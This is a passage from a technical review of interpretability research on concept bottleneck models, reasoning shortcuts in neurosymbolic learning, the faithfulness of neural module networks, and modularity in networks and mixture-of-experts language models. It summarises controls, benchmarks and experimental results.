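The cause was the way VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model proposes concepts for each species, and an object detector then looks for each concept only in photographs of that species. Suppose "bird pizza" is proposed for crows. The detector may mark it as present in some crow photographs, perhaps because they contain a bird, but it never looks for it in photographs of ravens or sparrows. All the positive examples are crows, so a network that learns to recognise "bird pizza" has in effect learned to recognise crows. The majority vote in Koh and colleagues' data also tied concepts to species, but more loosely, because several species could share an attribute.

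When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts now did slightly better than random ones when predictions used few concepts.

De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on their own model. It takes its concepts from an ordinary image network using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal activity into a larger or smaller set of units, only a few of which are active for any image. GPT-4.1 then names these units and labels images for them. With three to five concepts per prediction, the model did clearly better with the real names than with random words. With ten or more, it did about as well with random words. They acknowledge that even their restricted models identify far more birds from random words than expected by chance.

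A model can therefore pass or fail the control depending on how many concepts it is allowed to use. A comparison at one size is weak evidence about other sizes, so passing with five concepts would not justify a model that uses fifty.

### Scores that follow the class

The random-word tests replace every concept at once. To test whether an individual score responds to the concept it is named after, researchers need images of the same class that differ in that concept. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for CLIP in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*.

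For each concept, the researchers collected images of a class that usually has it, some with the concept visible and some without, and images of a second class that never has it. For monuments, for example, the class is an architectural style and the concept might be an arch. They compared average CLIP scores for the concept and counted how often images without it scored higher than images with it.

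| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Different class, concept absent | Absent scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

A coin toss would produce a failure rate of 50%. On all three datasets, the score depended far more on the class than on whether the concept was visible. CLIP seems to respond to what usually accompanies a concept, so a photograph of a bird with its tail out of view can still score highly for "tail".

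This affects how to interpret the 25-point drop in Tapli and colleagues' experiment. They used SAIL instead of CLIP, and SAIL may be better at detecting individual features. But if SAIL's scores also follow the class, relevant concepts would outperform random strings even if no score responded to the feature it was named after.

### Language models with named concepts

Developers have also built language models around named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that classifies texts and one that generates them. For classification, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and another model scores each text against each concept by comparing their numerical representations, much as CLIP compares images with words.

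Sun and colleagues then "correct" these scores by setting a concept's score to zero for every text outside the concept's class. On short film reviews, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary network. The improvement doesn't show that the corrected scores match the concepts' names better. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, for example, it now scores zero for every positive review, even one that complains about the price. VLG-CBM was able to work with "bird pizza" because of much the same link between concepts and classes, so random words might do well here too. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues compare their model with ordinary networks and other concept models, but not with a copy that has meaningless names.

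The researchers did test the names in other ways. They showed people the texts that most strongly activated a concept and asked how much they agreed with its name. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a rival design. When the researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from a model of business reviews, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews contained the concept. This suggests that the unit responds to complaints about price, but the 79% would be more informative alongside the rate for other negative reviews.

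Like Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model, the version that generates text has unnamed units, and at first it could largely bypass the named ones. Turning up the unit for a news topic produced text on that topic only 52% of the time. Sun and colleagues then trained the unnamed units to discard information about the topics, and the success rate rose to 85%. This success rate is better evidence than accuracy that the named units affect the output as their names suggest, at least for four broad topics whose labels came with the dataset.

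In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with many more named concepts. The model can trace its output to these human-readable concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the design, which uses a library of 33,732 concepts. An automated system proposed most of them from samples of text, and a trained annotator then labelled the full training corpus.

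For each word it predicts, the model divides its internal state into three parts: a contribution from the named concepts, a contribution from unnamed ones, and a residual. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the first two, so the parts always add up to the original state. Suppose the state is 10. If the named concepts contribute 2 and the unnamed ones 5, the residual is 3. If meaningless concepts replaced the named ones and contributed 7, the residual would be −2 and the total would still be 10. The technical report warns that a large residual could leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage this, training sometimes drops the residual and pushes the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones miss.

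Overall accuracy would therefore be a weak control for this model, because the other two parts could compensate for poor concepts. A more informative control would measure how much of each prediction comes from the named part, and whether that amount falls when the names are random.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes a control for the concept names. Human raters saw lists of words that were unusually common in the texts assigned to a concept, and scored how well different names fitted each list. The library's own names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. This is good evidence that the names describe the texts, at least for the 34 concepts in that part of the study. In an earlier part covering 100 concepts, people judged the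 word list incoherent or noisy in 17% of 303 responses.

But the word lists came from the annotated texts, not from the language model's internal units. A unit trained on the label "sports" could still carry other information, and the technical report gives the example of hidden information about gender. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a concept-bottleneck language model on meaningless concepts and compares it with the original. The technical report cites a related finding that, for ordinary language models, sparse autoencoders with random components match fully trained ones on some standard measures.

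### What passing the control would establish

A concept model passes the control if it does clearly worse with meaningless words than with relevant ones, given the same number of concepts and the same labelling procedure. This would show that the choice of words affects what the model learns, and would rule out what Tapli and colleagues found in linear models, where the names made no difference at all. Researchers who shuffle the gene pathways in biological networks look for the same kind of difference.

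The model's accuracy would not show that any particular concept matches its name. As with the names in McDermott's examples, someone could swap the names "black wings" and "hooked beak" after training without changing the accuracy.

Researchers can also read too much into a failure on this test. A linear model that is just as accurate with random strings may still, when trained on relevant concepts, have a score that closely tracks black wings. Its accuracy is no evidence of this, so researchers would have to check the score against photographs whose wing colour they know.

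Random strings are also an easy baseline to beat, because they have no connection with the classes. A harder control would use words that are associated with a class but describe nothing in the photograph. For example, "Tower of London" might get a high score for a photograph of a raven in a forest, because ravens live at the Tower. If a list of such words worked as well as a list of body parts, the original model's advantage over random strings would come from associations with the species, not from the bird's visible features.

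Comparisons within a class avoid this problem because the class stays the same while the named feature changes. For the "overpriced" unit in Sun and colleagues' model, researchers could compare negative reviews that complain about the price with negative reviews that complain only about the food.

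## Built-in rules that allow the wrong concepts

The concept models described so far learn how the label depends on the concepts, so training can make up for meaningless concept names. In some fields, such as arithmetic or traffic law, the designer already knows this dependence and can write it into the model. A neurosymbolic model combines a neural network that reads concepts from the input with fixed logical rules that derive the label from those concepts. Labelling concepts is expensive, so designers usually train these models on final labels alone and expect the rules to give each concept its intended meaning. Even true rules can fail to do this, no matter how much data there is.

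### Two bits and two rules

Suppose a network takes an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 and outputs a bit. The model applies this network to two images, and a fixed rule combines the two bits into a label. If the rule is exclusive-or (XOR), the label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The training data includes the correct labels but not the correct bits.

There are only four ways to read the images:

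| Reading | XOR for the pairs 00, 01, 11 | Sum for the pairs 00, 01, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 (correct) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 (swapped) | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Both as 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Both as 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

XOR and addition are both true rules, but only addition makes the concepts identifiable from the labels. With XOR, a model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, so the labels can't distinguish it from a model that reads them correctly. With addition, only the correct reading fits, because two 0s must add up to 0 and two 1s to 2.

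The swap causes errors when someone uses the bits. If the model reads the pair 0, 1 as 1, 0 and a person corrects only the first bit, the rule receives 0, 0 and gives the wrong label. This fault differs from leakage because the bits carry no extra information.

Addition works here partly because the network processes one image at a time. A network that processed both images together could output the two bits in reverse order without changing the sum.

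### Counting the readings that fit

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for such errors. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues then gave a general account in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), defining a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

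To count shortcuts, let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports in its place, and β the rules that turn concepts into a label. A reading α fits if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always fits. Any other reading that fits is a shortcut.

The count is simple when the network processes the whole input at once and the training data contain every combination. If n combinations share a label, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. The total is the product of these numbers over all labels. Two-bit XOR has two combinations for each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. For the sum of two bits, 1 × 2² × 1 = 4 readings fit.

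According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of readings that fit depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. They also show that if the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, every perfect solution in a system that uses probabilistic logic is a mixture of the readings that fit. So if only the correct reading fits, a model that predicts the labels perfectly must have the right concepts.

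*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler test for a single network applied to several images. The test gives the rule the same value in every position and checks whether different values always produce different labels. If they do, a low enough label error guarantees a low concept error. XOR fails the test because 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label. Addition passes, even with all ten digits, because doubling different digits gives different sums.

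### Shortcuts in digit addition

Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic systems. DeepProbLog calculates a label's probability by adding the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it. The semantic loss penalises a network during training for concepts that contradict the rules, and logic tensor networks do something similar using degrees of truth.

The first experiment used three-bit XOR and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. For each system, the researchers collected 30 training runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut when the network saw the whole input at once, but none had when it processed each bit or digit separately. Swapping 0 and 1, which allows a shortcut in two-bit XOR, doesn't work with three bits because it turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1, which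 has a different label.

Separate processing did not rule out the wrong concepts when the data were incomplete. In the second experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were both even or both odd. The network could then swap 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. For example, it could read 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which also makes 12. Solving the equations for these pairs gives 36 readings that fit, although the paper reports 49.

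The researchers tried three remedies. Reconstruction makes the model redraw the image from its concepts and a record of the handwriting style. An entropy penalty encourages the model to use all ten digits about equally often. Concept supervision provides concept labels, but only for the digits 4 and 9. The table gives the F1 score for labels first and for concepts second. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections.

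| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

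Without any remedy, two of the systems predicted the sums almost perfectly while misidentifying nearly every digit. Reconstruction alone didn't help. It discourages a network from merging two digits into one, but a network that has swapped digits in pairs can still reconstruct every image.

More surprisingly, concept labels for 4 and 9 barely improved two of the three systems on their own. Once those two digits are fixed, the sums determine all the others, so only the correct reading fits. But that holds only for a model that solves the task perfectly, and training may not produce one. In the logic tensor network, the researchers had also given the concept labels very little weight because the labels interfered with the rest of the training.

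Training on several tasks at once worked much better. In a smaller experiment, the model saw only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If it has to predict only their sums, it can get every answer right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If it also has to predict their products, this reading fails, because 0 × 2 would come out as 1. Concept scores were about 0 with sums alone, between 38 and 78 with products alone, and above 98 with both. However, designers need a second task that uses the same concepts, and labels for it.

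### Pedestrians and red lights

Traffic rules can also allow the wrong concepts. If a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network can report every pedestrian as a red light and still stop whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then keep driving when pedestrians were in the road.

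On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Adding an entropy penalty raised the concept score to 48.1. Concept labels raised it to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

Shortcuts don't explain all of the low concept score, since a network trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3. But for some actions, DeepProbLog reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Confusing pedestrians with red lights is an error of this kind, although the average scores don't show how often it occurred. The rules allow this confusion, and under idealised assumptions the number of readings of the concepts that fit them has more than 900 digits.

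To study such failures more systematically, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released rsbench in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It provides arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, and most include programs that generate new data. One task uses computer-generated traffic scenes, so researchers can train a model under ordinary traffic rules and test it under the ambulance's rules. DeepProbLog scored 80 for actions and 49 for concepts under the ordinary rules. Under the ambulance's rules, its action score fell to 62, and the logic tensor network's fell from 82 to 72.

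Poor concepts would be expected to cause these drops, but the drops don't reliably measure concept quality. A network built on CLIP had the lowest concept score of the five models, 43, yet its score for actions fell by only 9 points. The researchers had to extract its concepts after training, which can itself introduce errors.

### When the model also learns the rules

Models that learn the rules as well as the concepts can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call these errors joint reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Their definition excludes harmless changes of name. If a model swaps 0 and 1 but its learned rule swaps them back, for example, it doesn't count as a shortcut because a person can work out the correspondence.

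The researchers' main example is a network that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. Even with the correct rule built in, the network can report every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, a shortcut that still gives the right answers. With only a few different digits, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

They also prove that if this count is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts and rules, apart from harmless changes of name. The proof assumes that a model can't become more confident in a label by spreading probability across concept combinations that imply different labels.

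The experiments agree with the theory. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 98 for labels and 99 for concepts on ordinary addition, which has no shortcuts if the network reads one digit at a time. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 90 for labels and 9 for concepts. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 99 for labels and 43 for concepts on the same task.

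The researchers then left all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one out of the training data. A model can fit the remaining data by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, and matching pairs give 0. On the missing pairs this rule gives −1, which is wrong. A bottleneck model trained on these data scored 99 on familiar pairs and 1 on the missing ones. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing pairs to 40, and also training the rule on true concepts raised it to 97.

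In models that learn their rules, two other remedies, reconstruction and the entropy penalty, improved neither the concepts nor the rules. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image, stopped these models from merging different digits, but they still did not label the digits correctly.

### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

When two readings fit the labels equally well, a model's probabilities could at least reflect the ambiguity. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends spreading probability evenly over such readings. For the XOR pair (0, 1), the model would give 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0). Both readings have the label 1, so the model would still give that label a probability of 100%.

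Many neurosymbolic systems can't express this uncertainty because they predict each bit independently. Two independent coin tosses would produce 0, 0 or 1, 1 half the time, and both of those have the label 0. To predict the label confidently, these systems have to give one reading a high probability without evidence for it. Possible solutions are to predict the bits jointly or, as in the BEARS method, to combine several networks trained to disagree about the concepts.

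Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to a model that learns its rules. On the odd-or-even task, BEARS raised the concept F1 score from 7 to 30 and left the label F1 score at 99. On ordinary addition, where the labels do determine the concepts, it lowered the label score from 91 to 76 and the concept score from 92 to 87. F1 scores are not a good test of BEARS, because it is meant to show people which concepts they should not trust, and a model that correctly gives two readings similar probabilities will still often pick the wrong one.

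### Finding the problem before training

Before training a model, researchers can count the interpretations of its concepts that fit the built-in rules and the labels. This count can show that the labels will not determine the concepts. Comparing the concepts with labelled examples, or running a control with random words, requires a trained model.

rsbench includes a program for this, called countrss, which turns the task into a logical formula and counts its solutions. In one test, each of three predicted bits could depend on only one true bit. If the label is 1 only when all three bits are 1, six readings fit, one for each order of the bits. With XOR, 24 readings fit, because flipping any two bits also leaves the label unchanged. Both figures include the correct reading. With a single training example, the figure for XOR rises to 192. Designers can use such counts to choose which examples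 to collect or which concepts to label. In the experiment with even and odd pairs, for instance, a count would show that labels for 4 and 9 leave only one reading.

The count does not predict which concepts a network will learn. A network may learn the correct concepts even though shortcuts exist, or fail to learn them even when only the correct reading fits, as DeepProbLog did when trained with labels for 4 and 9. The count also relies on the designer having listed the right concepts and written the right rules.

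Counting can also be slow, so rsbench offers approximate counts for its more complex tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. Checking only whether two values can be swapped can miss shortcuts. The same paper gives an example where no swap fits the rules but a longer cycle does, as when a network reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1.

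## Modular networks whose modules do not do their named jobs

In a neurosymbolic model, the designer usually writes out the rules that turn concepts into an answer. Designers can also give each step of the reasoning its own module, a separate part of the network meant to learn one job during training. They choose the modules' names and the order in which they run, but training determines whether a module named "find" learns to locate things.

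### Assembling a network from a question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced this design for questions about images. A grammar parser turns each question into a layout, and the model connects its modules accordingly, so different questions run on different networks. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the model uses five modules:

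1. attend[red] produces a heatmap of the red shapes.
2. attend[circle] produces a heatmap of the circles.
3. re-attend[above] shifts the circle heatmap upwards, so that it covers the regions above the circles.
4. combine[and] keeps the regions that are in both the red heatmap and the shifted one.
5. measure[is] answers "yes" if anything is left.

The model uses the same attend[circle] module in every question about circles, and training adjusts all the modules together. Andreas and colleagues wrote that each module's specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". This is plausible, because a module that appears in many layouts has to work alongside many others. But training rewards only correct final answers, so the modules could learn to produce them in ways that don't match their names.

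### Checking each module's output

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how well modules did their named jobs. In one of their tasks, the model receives two photographs and a sentence, and decides whether the sentence is true. "All the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

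An object detector draws boxes around the objects in the photographs, and each module then gives every box a probability of being selected. The find module should select all the dogs, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The sentence is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs.

Suppose another sentence requires only the number of black dogs. If the find module selects only the black dogs and the filter module passes them all on, the count is still correct. The sentence "All the dogs are black" should expose this error, because the count of dogs would always match the count of black dogs. But the model's numerical representation of the word "dogs" also carries information about the rest of the sentence, so the find module can behave differently in different sentences.

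To check the modules, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected in 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues call the agreement between a module's actual and intended outputs *module-wise faithfulness*. They measured it with an F1 score and supplied the correct layouts so that parsing errors could not affect it. The highest possible score was 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector's boxes did not always fit the experts' boxes.

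| Model | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, count by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, count that allows for overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Same, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

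The first modular network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, but its modules rarely did their named jobs. Its count module received visual information about the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do much of the find module's job itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count module still returned the correct answer of three.

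Subramanian and colleagues then tried a count module that only adds up the probabilities. It learns nothing, so the total can be right only if the earlier modules supply suitable probabilities. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A third version, with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It recovered some of the lost accuracy without reducing faithfulness.

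Two further changes together raised faithfulness to 0.47, though accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than with the flexible count. One hid the words that a module was not supposed to use, so that find received "dogs" without "black". The other trained find and filter beforehand on a different dataset with labelled boxes, much as concept labels train the parts of a bottleneck model.

A score of 0.47 is still only about half the maximum, and scores vary widely between objects. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.05 for safety pins, so a reader who checked it on dogs would trust it too much on safety pins.

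### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules that answer questions about paragraphs, often by counting or comparing numbers. Each of these modules spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the paragraph. For 215 questions, annotators marked the phrases that each module should select. The faithfulness score adds up −ln(weight on the phrase) over the marked phrases, so lower is better. The best possible score can be above 0. If a paragraph mentions four touchdowns, the find module scores best by giving each a weight of ¼, for a score of 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone.

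With training on answers and some example layouts, the average score was 11.2 (lower is better). Adding approximate labels for the modules that find numbers and dates improved it to 6.5, and performance on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Other modules without labels of their own also improved. For example, the score for find fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

The choice of modules also affected faithfulness. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4. For a question about the longest touchdown, the "find" module then had to select the longest one itself instead of selecting every touchdown. In models trained without example layouts, adding a module that could answer directly from the text raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5. Like the unnamed units in some concept models, this module let the network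 bypass the readable parts.

The evidence is mixed on whether testing a model on unfamiliar kinds of question can reveal unfaithful modules. Subramanian and colleagues trained text models on questions involving "maximum" and "greater than", then tested them on "minimum" and "less than". Labels for the modules raised performance on these new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. On the photographs, however, more faithful models did no better on longer layouts or new combinations of modules, and the least faithful model tended to do best.

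### Separate wiring and distinct jobs

There are three questions to ask about a modular network, and each needs its own test:

- *Are the parts separately wired?* Researchers can answer this by counting the connections within and between the parts.
- *Does each part do a distinct job?* The most direct test is ablation, which means switching off one part and measuring which abilities get worse. Removing a part should harm its own job much more than the others, and more than removing a random part of the same size would.
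- *Do the jobs match divisions in the world?* Researchers have to compare the parts with something outside the network, such as human annotation or the rules that generated the data.

A network's modules can be wired separately and do different jobs without doing the jobs the designer named them for. If modules named "find" and "filter" instead handled the left and right halves of every photograph, ablation would show that they do different jobs, but their names would be wrong.

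Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether separate wiring leads to distinct jobs. Their network has two sub-networks of 100 neurons, and each receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each sub-network can therefore specialise in its own digit and signal to the other only whether that digit is odd or even.

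The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that were present. All the possible connections inside the sub-networks were present, so the share of connections that were internal was 1/(1 + p). In a randomly connected network it would be one half. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is the difference between the two:

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2

This is 0 when the sub-networks are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are completely separate.

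Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Retraining.* They passed each sub-network's output through only five neurons, froze everything before that point, and retrained the last connections to recognise one of the digits. A specialised sub-network should allow good recognition of its own digit and poor recognition of the other. Without the narrow passage, even a sub-network with random connections would have supported excellent recognition, so the test would have measured nothing about training.
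- *Weight masks.* They searched for the 5% of connections that were most useful for recognising one digit, and checked how many were in each sub-network.
- *Correlation.* They kept one digit fixed and changed the other. A specialised sub-network's activity should stay similar when only the other sub-network's digit changes.

The score for each measure is the result for the sub-network's own digit minus the result for the other digit, with the difference divided by the sum of the two results. A score of 1 means the sub-network specialises completely in its own digit, and 0 means it does not specialise in it at all.

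All three scores rose as the connections became sparser. The retraining and correlation scores began to show specialisation only when Q was above 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The weight-mask score increased substantially from a Q of about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, there was little or no specialisation, even though about 85% of all connections were inside the sub-networks.

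Three quite different measures agree, so the result is unlikely to come from a flaw in one of them. The exact threshold may be specific to this task, in which the sub-networks need to exchange only one bit of information.

The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used smaller sub-networks and replaced the weight masks with ablation. It found the same sharp rise in specialisation near complete separation, but less specialisation when the two digits were often equal, since recognising one then helped identify the other. When both sub-networks received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both.

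Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the sub-networks exchanged information, so a single measurement at the end could miss specialisation that existed a few steps earlier.

### Experts that share their work

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The name "expert" suggests that each one has a speciality, such as mathematics or Spanish.

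In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether groups of experts act as modules in Command A+, a language model with 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each piece of text. For each of six abilities (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they identified the 16 experts that the router favoured most. They fixed these sets in advance, then switched off each one and compared the damage with that from switching off 16 random experts. A set counted as a module only if removing it did more harm than removing random experts and harmed any other ability at most a third as much as its own.

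Only the Arabic set passed a cautious version of this test. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. On the logarithmic scale used for the test, the increase was 1.80 for Arabic and 0.43 for English, the next most affected language.

Whether other sets looked selective depended on the texts and the measure of damage the researchers used. The Spanish set looked selective on one collection of texts, but on another, removing it harmed Arabic about a third as much as Spanish. The mathematics set looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but when they counted solved problems, scores fell by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures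 are imprecise. Still, an ablation result from one kind of text or one measure of damage may not hold for another.

### Matching modules to known rules

There is no agreed list of the rules behind ordinary text, so researchers can't check whether a language model's experts match them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from rules they had chosen. In the simplest case, each rule is a formula

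y = αx₁ + βx₂

with its own values of α and β. The input includes x₁, x₂ and a label for the rule that applies. The researchers gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, so that one module could learn each rule. They supplied new data at every training step, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

To compare modules with rules, they recorded how much each module contributed under each rule. Suppose there are two rules, and the contributions are:

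| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rule 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A perfect match would have a single 1 in every row and column, and 0 everywhere else. The alignment measure is the distance to the nearest perfect match, regardless of which module goes with which rule. Here the average distance is 0.15, compared with 0.5 if both modules always contributed half. Mittal and colleagues also measured collapse, in which some modules go almost unused while others cover several rules.

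Researchers trained about 20,000 models. Ordinary modular networks usually predicted slightly better than a single large network, but their modules were far from matching the rules perfectly. Alignment and collapse both worsened as the number of rules increased. Using only the rule's label to choose which modules ran helped a little.

In another version, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module. This version usually predicted best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks could have represented the same arrangement, and it would generally have improved their predictions, but training did not find it. This differs from the black dogs problem, where two arrangements gave the same count, so the answer could not be used to choose between them. Better training might find the arrangement here. Mittal and colleagues did not tune their training settings for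 each model, and they suggest trying methods that make networks use all their modules more evenly.

### Modules that cut across neurons

The tests so far have examined parts that the designer defined. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that looking only at their two sub-networks could miss specialised structure spread across both. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such structure in directions of activity, which are patterns across many neurons.

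Suppose a network uses a quantity a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Switching off either neuron harms both tasks, because neither a nor b can be worked out from the remaining neuron alone. Adding the two neurons' activities gives 2a, and subtracting one from the other gives 2b. If researchers remove the part of the activity that depends on a, the neurons become b and −b, so the first task fails and the second is unaffected. The network therefore has two functional modules, each spread across both neurons.

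Saha and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on 11 tasks. They chose two tasks with little in common: responding opposite to a signal, and reporting which of two signals is stronger. For each task, they searched for a set of directions that contained enough information to perform it. They then removed each set while the network was running and measured how much accuracy fell on both tasks.

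Their index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to 0. For example, suppose removing the first set lowers performance on the first task by 60 percentage points and on the second by 5, while removing the second set lowers performance on the second task by 50 and on the first by 10. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

Earlier research had found no clear groups of specialised neurons in networks whose neurons use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. Removing groups of neurons there gave an index of 0.00, and searching for better groups raised it only to 0.08. Using directions at right angles to each other gave 0.37, and using directions at any angle gave 0.47. In networks with softplus neurons, removing groups of neurons already gave 0.59.

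A flexible enough search might find separate directions in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index stayed close to 0, even with the most favourable settings. They also trained networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The directions the search found had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random directions with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for a search with shuffled labels. These controls are good evidence that the separation already existed in the networks.

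The motion and colour networks also contained decodable information that they did not rely on. A single direction predicted motion strength fairly well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues also report separate directions for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. For these models, they checked whether each set of directions could retrieve images or sentences that shared the property it was supposed to represent. Successful retrieval shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately.

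Mixture-of-experts models may also have specialised structure that doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons in six such models by how much they contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different samples of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

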